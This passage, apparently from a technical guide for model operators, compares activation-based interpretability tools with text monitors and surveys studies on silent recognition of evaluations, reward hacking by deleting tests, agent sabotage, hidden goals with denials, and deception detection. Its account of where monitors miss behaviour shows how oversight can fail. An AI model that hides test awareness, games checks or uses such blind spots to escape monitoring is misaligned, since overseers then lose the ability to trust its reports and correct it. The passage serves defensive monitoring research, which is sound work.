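With five layers, total throughput fell by up to 29.9%. Part of the loss comes from memory use. On Llama 3.1 70B, split across four 80 GB GPUs, a suite of five autoencoders took 11.5 GB per GPU that the key-value cache could otherwise have used. The server handled about 35 long requests at once with the suite loaded, and about 50 after ORIGAMI switched it off and returned the memory to the cache.

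Turning off only the autoencoders' computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and freeing their memory added another 20%. An operator who wants features only during investigations should therefore unload the autoencoders the rest of the time, or replay the stored tokens on another machine.

### Features against plain probes

Features contain no information beyond what is already in the hidden state, but they could make that information easier to use, for example by letting a classifier learn from fewer examples. Researchers test this by training one classifier on the features and another of the same kind on the raw activations.

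Most results from 2025 favoured raw activations. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* summarises this work, although its own results favoured features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that classifiers trained on features usually did no better than ordinary probes. A Google DeepMind team found that such classifiers generalised less well to unfamiliar data, and announced in the title of its report that it was "deprioritising" research on sparse autoencoders. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, but in the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, two of its staff also discuss cases where raw activations work better, including the detection of personal data.

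#### Personal data at Rakuten

The Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages before its AI agent processed them further. Goodfire could not train a detector on real messages for privacy reasons, so it used artificial ones. It ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B as a sidecar, a small model that runs alongside the main one. A sparse autoencoder turned the activations after layer 12 into features, and a classifier used those features to label every token.

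On real messages in English and Japanese, this detector found more personal data than any of the probes on raw activations. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones, including the large gap between artificial and real messages, the Japanese text and the smaller dictionary. On English text alone, the probe on raw activations did better.

When asked directly to find the personal data, the sidecar model had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the detector. According to Goodfire, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as the detector but cost 10 and 500 times as much, respectively.

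But a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, found as many items as the detector with exactly the right boundaries, and more items when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that the detector is more flexible because an operator can add a new category without retraining a whole model or risking worse performance on the old categories. For an operator who needs only one fixed list of categories, fine-tuning a small model is a better first step.

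Rakuten deployed the detector, which Goodfire describes as the first known use of sparse autoencoders as a safeguard in a company's product. Because it uses a sidecar, the detector also works with any main model, even a closed one. But it reads how Llama processes the user's message, so it can't reveal anything about the main model's state.

### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle answers questions about a hidden state, such as "Is the model confident that this statement is accurate?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by training a small adapter on a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains the question and a placeholder token. After the copy's second layer, a program adds the hidden state $h$ to the placeholder's own vector $r$:

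$$r \leftarrow r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The scaling gives the two vectors the same length, so neither dominates. The copy then generates its answer as usual. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about a system prompt that it is not given.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. One writes a description $z$ of the hidden state, and the other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training minimises the average error:

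$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse and the writer receives a lower reward. The finished systems explained 60 to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

Verbal descriptions of activations are most useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they later found such examples in the data.

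Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a model with the same hidden objective about reward models. Agents with the descriptions could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of the set-ups. When the agents could search only the first stage of the training data, a plain search worked well and the descriptions added nothing. Operators of open-weight models rarely have that data, so the result without it is closer to their situation. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

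### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly name the dynasty but cite a chronicle the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

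Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much this matters to someone who reads the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote one true statement and several false variants that changed one or two details. If the true statement was "The user wants to renew a passport from Berlin", a variant might say "from Vienna". A judge, also a language model, then had to pick out the true statement. On Denamganaï's scale, 0% is the judge's result with an unrelated description and 100% is a perfect one:

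| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the activation | 12% | About 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% | 92–100% |

The judge scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with logit-lens words. But the descriptions worked well for an easier task, identifying which of several conversations a statement came from, with scores of 58 to 74% for Qwen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

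This failure matters little to an operator, since the judge could have read the conversation. A second test examined whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The conversation doesn't reveal this, so Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

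A good reconstruction score does not guarantee accurate descriptions. Suppose the writer swaps "Danube" and "Rhine" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the hidden state. If $W$ is the writer and $\sigma$ the swap, then

$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ W) = R\circ W$$

The score stays the same, but a human reader sees the name of the wrong river every time. Such private codes are probably not the main problem in practice, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines the more common risk, a false detail that happens to help the reconstruction.

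Activation oracles make similar mistakes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and vague answers as their main faults. Another problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the operator could have read the text instead. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how a fine-tuned oracle can also have blind spots for particular concepts.

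An operator can get more reliable answers by asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only the cases in which most answers agree. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle to find a secret word that a model had learned not to reveal, and 46.6% of its answers were right. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles and found no useful signal in the confidence they stated. If the operator can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better than repeated sampling or asking how confident it is.

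Better training also reduces the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This raised accuracy substantially, but applying the same rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which an operator can inspect. This method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the general content than the best earlier method, and up to 9 points more of the details.

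Even an accurate description may add little to what a better reader can infer from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess writers' ages and native languages, and when books were written. Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the texts, but Claude Opus 4.8, given only the texts, did much better than Qwen did with the descriptions.

### What is available for which model

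By May 2026, the Qwen team had released a toolkit of sparse autoencoders for its own models, according to a commenter in the forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (instagraham, 2026). Google DeepMind had published a set for Gemma 3 in December 2025. The same thread lists Anthropic's natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B.

If nobody has published a tool for a model, the operator has to train one:

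| Tool | What to train | Example of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | – |
| J-lens | One matrix per layer | 1,000 prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder | An encoder and a decoder per layer | 268 million weights for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B |
| Activation oracle | An adapter for a copy of the model | 50 million tokens in Bauer and colleagues' tests |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model | 1.5 days on 16 H100s for the main stage on Gemma 3 27B |

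The J-lens is the best starting point for most operators. *U-Space* (2026) cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a J-lens fitted on even ten prompts is better than the established alternatives. Fitting the lens requires gradients, which inference engines do not compute, so the operator needs a training library and more memory than serving requires.

A sparse autoencoder needs far more data. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B for a billion tokens would fill 8 TB, so it is easier to train the autoencoder while the model produces the activations than to store them first.

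Operators of fine-tuned models may be able to reuse a tool made for the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders transferred well between versions of a model, but did not study this carefully.

### From discovery to monitoring

A tool can be good for discovery but useless as a monitor. In discovery, an investigator looks for a possible explanation, and several wrong guesses are acceptable because each one will be checked. A monitor has to apply the same test to every request, with a known rate of false alarms.

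In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate simple mazes. At many points in its reasoning, they tried to read from its activations which of four moves it would choose if it had to answer immediately. The move that the J-lens ranked highest matched the model's choice 27% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The lens was still useful for choosing which tokens to probe. For every token, Dimofte and colleagues added up the probability that the lens gave to words about direction. At the 20 tokens with the highest totals in each chain of reasoning, a linear probe predicted the move with 80% accuracy, compared with 61% at random tokens. The lens was less useful for choosing a layer, because picking one near the middle worked about as well.

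A list of suspicious words would also make a poor alarm. Using 40 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the J-lens of a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, and almost none in a normal model. Even if none of the 40 prompts had triggered an alarm in the normal model, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%, or 9,000 false alarms for a service with 100,000 requests a day. Some of these words also appear for innocent reasons. For example, "fictional" often ranks high when a model is playing a character.

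The same word list is better suited to a one-time check of weights from an unfamiliar source. The operator can run a few dozen ordinary prompts through both the downloaded model and the developer's original and compare the J-lens words. A large difference would justify a closer look, but finding none would not rule out a backdoor, because the trigger may not correspond to any word in the model's vocabulary.

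Natural language autoencoders are too slow to monitor all traffic, since they write about 500 tokens for every activation. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging the activations of up to 256 tokens and describing the average. This worked for invented facts that filled a whole passage, but averaging diluted the signal from a secret word that was detectable mainly at the start of the answer.

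When a description suggests a hypothesis, the operator can test it in ordinary ways, such as changing the prompt or searching the fine-tuning data. If the problem is real and could recur, the next step is to label examples and train a probe, or to find a signal in the text. Correcting the training data repaired the model that answered in Russian, and a simple language detector on the output would catch any recurrence.

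## What written reasoning shows and what activations add

When a reasoning model gives a suspicious answer, the easiest place to look for an explanation is the text it wrote beforehand. Closed services often summarise or hide this text, but an operator has all of it in the token record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports tests of open-weight reasoning models given misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. For gpt-oss-120b, it missed over 90%. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so reading the full reasoning would not have helped. Activations might reveal what both leave out, but so far they have done so only for some kinds of behaviour.

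### Incomplete, unfaithful and late reasoning

A state inside the model, such as a leaning towards one answer, is verbalised if the model's text mentions it and unverbalised otherwise. The reasoning can mention something that the answer leaves out, as with the hints above.

Suppose a user asks in which river a barge sank in 1911 and adds, "My professor thinks it was the Elbe." The model answers "Elbe", but it would have answered "Rhine" without the remark. Its reasoning could fall short in several ways:

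- It is incomplete if it discusses shipping on the Elbe, which did affect the answer, but leaves out the professor.
- It is unfaithful if it credits a newspaper report that had no effect on the answer.
- It is late if it mentions the professor only after 800 tokens, although the activations favoured "Elbe" from the start.

Late reasoning is a problem only if a monitor has to act before the model writes the important sentence. It doesn't matter to an investigator who reads the conversation the next day.

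*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three kinds of unfaithful reasoning and a test for each. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. The operator can test for this by adding or removing a cue, such as a professor's remark, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the cue when the answer changes. A model may also use the written steps as room for computation that they don't describe, in which case altering the steps does not affect the answer as a reader would expect. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words, so that paraphrasing the reasoning makes its answers worse. These tests don't require capturing activations, but they do require running the model again, usually several times.

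### Decisions that appear before the reasoning

Activations can reveal what a model will decide before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests with lists of available tools and let the models decide whether to call one. They replayed the finished texts and trained linear probes to predict the decision from hidden states at nine points. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUROC was above 95% in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 90% in the fourth. It dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to almost 100% by the end.

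To find out whether the decision depends on what the probes read, the researchers changed the activations, a technique called steering. They averaged the hidden states that preceded tool calls ($\mu_+$) and those that preceded other responses ($\mu_-$), then added a multiple of the difference:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one away from it. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the reasoning models' decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, while steering with a vector for an unrelated distinction reversed none.

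The reasoning often justified the new decision. In one test, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool was a volume control. Normally the model explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models classified such reversals on one benchmark. Of the 58 new tool calls on which they agreed, Qwen justified 53 with invented facts or assumptions.

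None of this shows that an operator needs activations to predict a tool call. The prompt lists the tools, so a language model that reads only the prompt could often guess whether one of them fits the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not include such a model in their comparison.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared predictions from activations with predictions from the written reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the final answer at each stage of the reasoning, using three methods. An attention probe predicted the answer from the activations. Forced answering cut the reasoning short and prompted the model to answer immediately. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the reasoning so far and named an answer only if the text pointed to one.

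On easy questions from the MMLU-Redux benchmark, which mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate long before the monitor. On hard science questions from GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable only gradually, whichever method the researchers used. They measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changed during the reasoning, with zero meaning that both improved at the same rate:

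| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On an easy question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything, yet the model went through all four options three times. The gap between the probe and the monitor on such questions is partly due to the monitor's instructions, which required Gemini to wait for evidence in the text even though it could probably have answered many of the questions itself.

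An operator can save compute by ending the reasoning once the probe's confidence reaches a set threshold. With DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on easy questions, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on hard questions. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### Forecasting harmful answers

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested whether activations can reveal a harmful answer before the model writes it. They sent harmful and harmless requests to seven open-weight reasoning models and used another model, WildGuard, to label the answers. Their probe gives a new score at every token of the prompt and the reasoning, which produces a curve that they call a probe trajectory. For comparison, three language models read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. These are the AUROC scores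 for four of the seven models:

| Model | Best text reader | Probe trained on the model's own answers | Probe trained on public examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 85% | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 93% | 82% |

The probes did better on all seven models, but they were much weaker when the reasoning looked safe and the answer was harmful, which is when an operator would need them most. They caught only about 40% of those cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. They could also fail on unfamiliar data, as when the probe for Gemma 4 12B, trained on one public dataset, scored 31% on another, which is worse than guessing. A second classifier, trained on the new dataset to recognise patterns in the curve, such as trends and jumps, raised the score to 93%.

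If an operator can wait for the finished answer, a text monitor can check it before the server releases it, so the operator does not have to forecast it. Forecasting is useful mainly for stopping a long generation early.

Unlike the probes, the text readers in this comparison also had no training for the task. Training can make a large difference. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-3-7B-Think to read the original model's reasoning and forecast how often the model would repeat its answer and which parts of the prompt the answer depended on. The copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute. Its only input was text, so the text contained evidence that the larger models had missed. A probe may therefore beat an untrained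 reader because it was trained, not because it reads activations. *A False Average* (2026) also warns against treating such a result as proof of hidden knowledge.

### A model that silently recognises tests

Operators usually test a model before deploying it. If the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, the results are misleading, and its written reasoning may not show that it recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11%.

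Tools for detecting silent recognition are hard to test because nobody knows which prompts triggered it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answers when it recognizes an evaluation. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to keep using the symbol in its answers without mentioning evaluations in its reasoning.

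The symbol mostly worked as intended. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset tested. When the prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5% to 94%. But with that same statement, the rate stayed below 7% on two benchmarks in which the model acts as an agent. A missing symbol therefore does not prove that the model failed to recognise a test.

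The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations. They used ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens words and 18 ways of reading an activation oracle's answer. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. This is the AUROC of the best version of each method, just before the reasoning begins:

| Method | WildChat (user conversations) | BBH (reasoning problems) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
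|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79% | 85% | 51% | 53% | 66% |
| J-lens | 82% | 78% | 66% | 52% | 72% |
| Activation oracle | 56% | 72% | 70% | 52% | 63% |

None of the methods was reliable. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness, and on Triggers all three methods performed close to chance. The table probably overstates their performance, because it shows only the versions that did best on these same datasets. The BBH scores mean little because the first word of a BBH prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 97%.

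A direction that works for steering may also be useless for detection. One of the probes scored 48% on WildChat, but adding its direction to the activations raised the share of answers containing the symbol from 15% to 38%.

None of these tools can reliably rule out that a model recognised a test. A better precaution is to make the test resemble ordinary use, for example by taking requests from real traffic.

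### Reward hacking, sabotage and lies

A coding agent can pass its tests by fixing the code or by deleting the test that fails. Deleting the test is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the check without doing the task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 coding sessions from Qwen3-8B and compared several detectors. The AUROC compares cheating and honest sessions on the same programming problem:

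| Detector | AUROC | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 98.7% | 3.2 ms |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 98.5% | 1.2 ms |
| Activation probes and file features | 99.7% | 8.4 ms |
| Qwen3-8B prompted as a text monitor | 78.5% | 35.7 ms |

The probe was far better than the text monitor but barely better than the file features, which include signs such as edited tests. Comparing the test files before and after the agent's work is therefore a good first step for an operator. The probe is more useful when the agent cannot edit the tests, or when the operator wants to intervene before the code is finished. Its AUROC was already 95% three-quarters of the way through the agent's last turn.

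Jiang and colleagues had to permit cheating in the prompt, because only 0.9% of 4,000 sessions contained cheating without that permission. On a different benchmark, the same kind of probe scored only 63%. Detectors trained only on shortcuts that had fooled the grader often ranked failed attempts to cheat as less suspicious than honest work, so an operator who wants to catch attempts has to label the failed ones too.

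The signal can appear at different times in different models. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on varying shares of reward-hacking examples and applied classifiers to sparse-autoencoder features. The classifier score was highest early in the reasoning in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen. A monitor that reads only the beginning could therefore work on Llama and fail on Qwen. But the training labels recorded which fine-tuned version had written a text, not whether that text contained a hack, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the fine-tuning.

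Alfano and colleagues cite two other projects from 2026 on detecting a model's own misconduct. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear probe, with a label for each token, to detect signs of misalignment. Bergen and colleagues used internal representations to monitor reward hacking during evaluations.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, looked for sabotage by agents instructed to complete a hidden side task. They trained probes on nearly 153,000 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. After each of the agent's tool calls, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compared the probe's scores.

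On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the steps the agent took after the sabotage began, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged a share at least 25 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. But the text monitors were given only the agent's actions, not its reasoning, where the agent might have mentioned the side task.

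In another of their tests, eight fine-tuned models had hidden goals and denied them. The same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another, so a reader could not tell which it was from the text alone. The probes scored between 90% and 99.7% on five of the eight models. But comparing the model's logprobs for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" did just as well, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

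### Does incomplete reasoning make activations necessary?

The argument that operators need activations because reasoning text leaves things out depends on four premises:

1. The text leaves out something that affects the model's behaviour.
2. The operator would act differently if it knew about the omission.
3. A tool can read the missing information from activations reliably and early enough.
4. No cheaper signal provides the same information.

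The experiments with hints show that written reasoning leaves out some influences on the answer. One counterargument is that a model cannot leave out everything, because it cannot complete a hard task without writing down some of the steps. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on hard science questions supports this. But the argument doesn't cover simple misconduct such as deleting a test, which takes hardly any planning. It may also weaken as models improve. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's report that its closed model GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern in the DeepSeek-R1 family, where probes could extract the answers to the same questions earlier in larger models than in smaller ones.

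Many omissions from written reasoning are harmless. If a model recalls at once that the Danube runs through Vienna and then writes 300 tokens of unnecessary deliberation, the operator wastes some compute but the user still gets the right answer. Recognising a test may also change little. In work by Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing statements about being in an evaluation had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers, although other studies found larger effects on behaviour. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), linear probes detected errors planted in the context of five models with an AUROC above 98%, but could not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. An operator therefore could not use a high probe score to identify which answers needed correcting.

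A decision that a probe can read early may still change. In the tool-call experiments, the probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in just over 80% of cases, so the model may have changed its decision in many of the others. The steering results do not show whether the decision was fixed before the reasoning began, because Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector throughout the reasoning, not just before it. In an example from Boppana and colleagues about a line of Python code, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be correct for Python 2. DeepSeek-R1 then took into account that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer, so ending the reasoning at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong one. For a dangerous tool call, the operator can treat an early score as a warning and decide whether to allow the call once the model issues it, because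 the server can hold the call before running it.

Using activations has worked better than reading the reasoning text for predicting answers to easy questions and forecasting harmful answers. Activations offered almost no advantage on hard questions given to DeepSeek-R1, and no method reliably detected when a model recognized a test without saying so. For reward hacking and sabotage, it is still unclear which approach works better, because the text monitors were either weak or had no access to the reasoning.

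Simpler methods can replace activations in several of these cases. Forced answering reveals an early answer without capture software, and rerunning the request without a hint shows whether the hint mattered. But both require extra generation, while a probe uses activations the model has already computed. An operator who investigates a few suspicious answers a week can do without the probe, but one who has to check every request may use less compute with it.

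## Why deeper observation stops adding knowledge

Four things limit what an operator can learn by adding probes, recording more layers, or describing every hidden state in more detail. Activations hold no information about the outside world that the tokens lack. Nobody has reliable labels for properties such as intent, so nobody can properly test a probe for them. A probe can detect a property that doesn't affect what the model does. And some facts never enter the model's computation.

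### The data-processing inequality

Let $Y$ be a fact about the world, such as whether a user really works for a bank, and let $X$ be the tokens of the request. Their mutual information is the amount by which seeing the tokens reduces uncertainty about the fact:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H$ is entropy. The weights are the same for every request, so the tokens alone determine the activations $A$. The data-processing inequality then gives

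$$I(Y;A)\le I(Y;X)$$

Anything the activations reveal about the user was therefore already in the tokens. If a bank clerk and a fraudster send the same message, word for word, the hidden states are identical, so a probe can't tell the two people apart no matter how many layers it reads.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the inequality to prove that the vectors of BERT, an early language model, cannot hold more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. The paper also estimates that the vectors reveal more about a word's part of speech than the word alone does in only five of eleven languages. A probe that reads parts of speech from BERT with high accuracy is therefore mostly recognising words. For the grammatical links between words, the vectors reveal more than the words alone in every language tested,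 but at most 12% more.

### Information that a limited observer can use

The inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In theory the messages contain the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but in practice they are useless until someone does. Decryption greatly increases the information a reader can use without increasing the mutual information.

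To measure this, Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a family $\mathcal V$ of prediction methods, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprisal of the best method in the family, and usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 f(Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

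Suppose users write one of four film reviews, all equally common, and the operator wants to know which are positive. The last column is a number that an invented model computes in one of its layers:

| Review | Contains "not" | Contains "bad" | Positive | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Not good | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Not bad | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |

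A linear classifier can only give each word a weight and add up the weights. "Not" occurs in one positive and one negative review, and so does "bad", so no choice of weights does better than giving every review a 50% chance of being positive. The classifier therefore gets zero bits of usable information from the words. It gets one bit from the hidden number, because the model has already combined the words. The mutual information with the review's sentiment is one bit in both cases.

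Real data show the same difference. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares activation probes with a classifier that uses only counts of words and word pairs. For sentiment, the count-based classifier reached an AUROC of 83%, while a probe transferred from another model without new labels reached 97%. For toxic language and jailbreaks, the count-based classifier reached 90 to 98%, because insults and typical attack phrases make such text easy to identify.

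Activations help more when a request's wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, giving it a label on each of three scales. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations got all three labels right 60% of the time. Three text classifiers, the best of which used more than word counts, did so 36 to 39% of the time.

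None of those text classifiers was a large language model, and such a model might have found as much in the text. Usable information depends on the observer's budget, so activations add less for an operator who can afford to run a strong model on every request.

An operator can measure the benefit directly. *Conditional probing* (2021) is about usable information beyond a baseline, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines the same idea in plain terms. With the text as the baseline, the quantity is

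$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y\mid X)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,A)$$

In practice, the operator trains one classifier on the text and another on the text plus the activations, then compares their losses on new data. In the film example, the difference is one bit. If the losses are 0.30 and 0.29 bits, capturing the activations has barely improved the prediction.

### Facts about the model itself

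So far $Y$ has been a fact about the world. If $Y$ is instead what the model will do next, the inequality gives much weaker support for stopping observation, because what the model does depends on the weights as well as the tokens.

Suppose a company runs two fine-tuned versions of a model and sends each request to one of them at random. A user writes, "Delete the old backups." One version asks for confirmation and the other deletes them at once. A text monitor that reads the request, without knowing which version received it, faces one bit of uncertainty about the next step $Z$. If the versions' hidden states differ by the end of the prompt, a probe can remove that uncertainty:

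$$I(Z;A\mid X)=1\text{ bit},\qquad I(Z;A\mid X,w)=0$$

If both versions act deterministically, the second equation applies to an observer who also knows the weights $w$ and can use them to run the model and see what it does. The operator has the weights and can do this, but running the model takes time, and the backups may be gone by then. An early score from activations is a shortcut to a result the operator could also get by running the model.

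The shortcut is less valuable if the operator can wait for the output, or if the text monitor is a copy of the served model. A copy has nearly the same weights, which may partly explain why a fine-tuned copy predicted the original model's behaviour better than much larger models did.

### When nobody can supply the label

People mostly agree on whether a request asks for a phishing email, so an operator can check a phishing probe against their judgement. Deception probes are harder to check. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception, by which they mean a model trying to create a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Whether a case qualifies depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which researchers can't determine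 from the transcript alone.

In a widely used test, a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, trades on an illegal tip and then denies to its boss that it did so. The model may be trying to fool someone, or it may be acting the part that the prompt gave it. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent questioned by the president about a security breach. It denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the test labels the agent's denial as deception, a detector that correctly treats it as fiction will be marked wrong.

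Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. When Gemini called itself Qwen, it was arguably reporting a belief rather than lying. By contrast, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked with the Secret Service agent and similar roles.

One way around the problem is to label a case as deceptive when the model's reasoning text includes an admission of deception. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but incomplete. Every positive example then contains words about deceiving someone, so a probe that reacts only to those words would get a perfect score. The test would not show whether the probe detects deception that the reasoning text doesn't mention, which is when the operator needs activations most.

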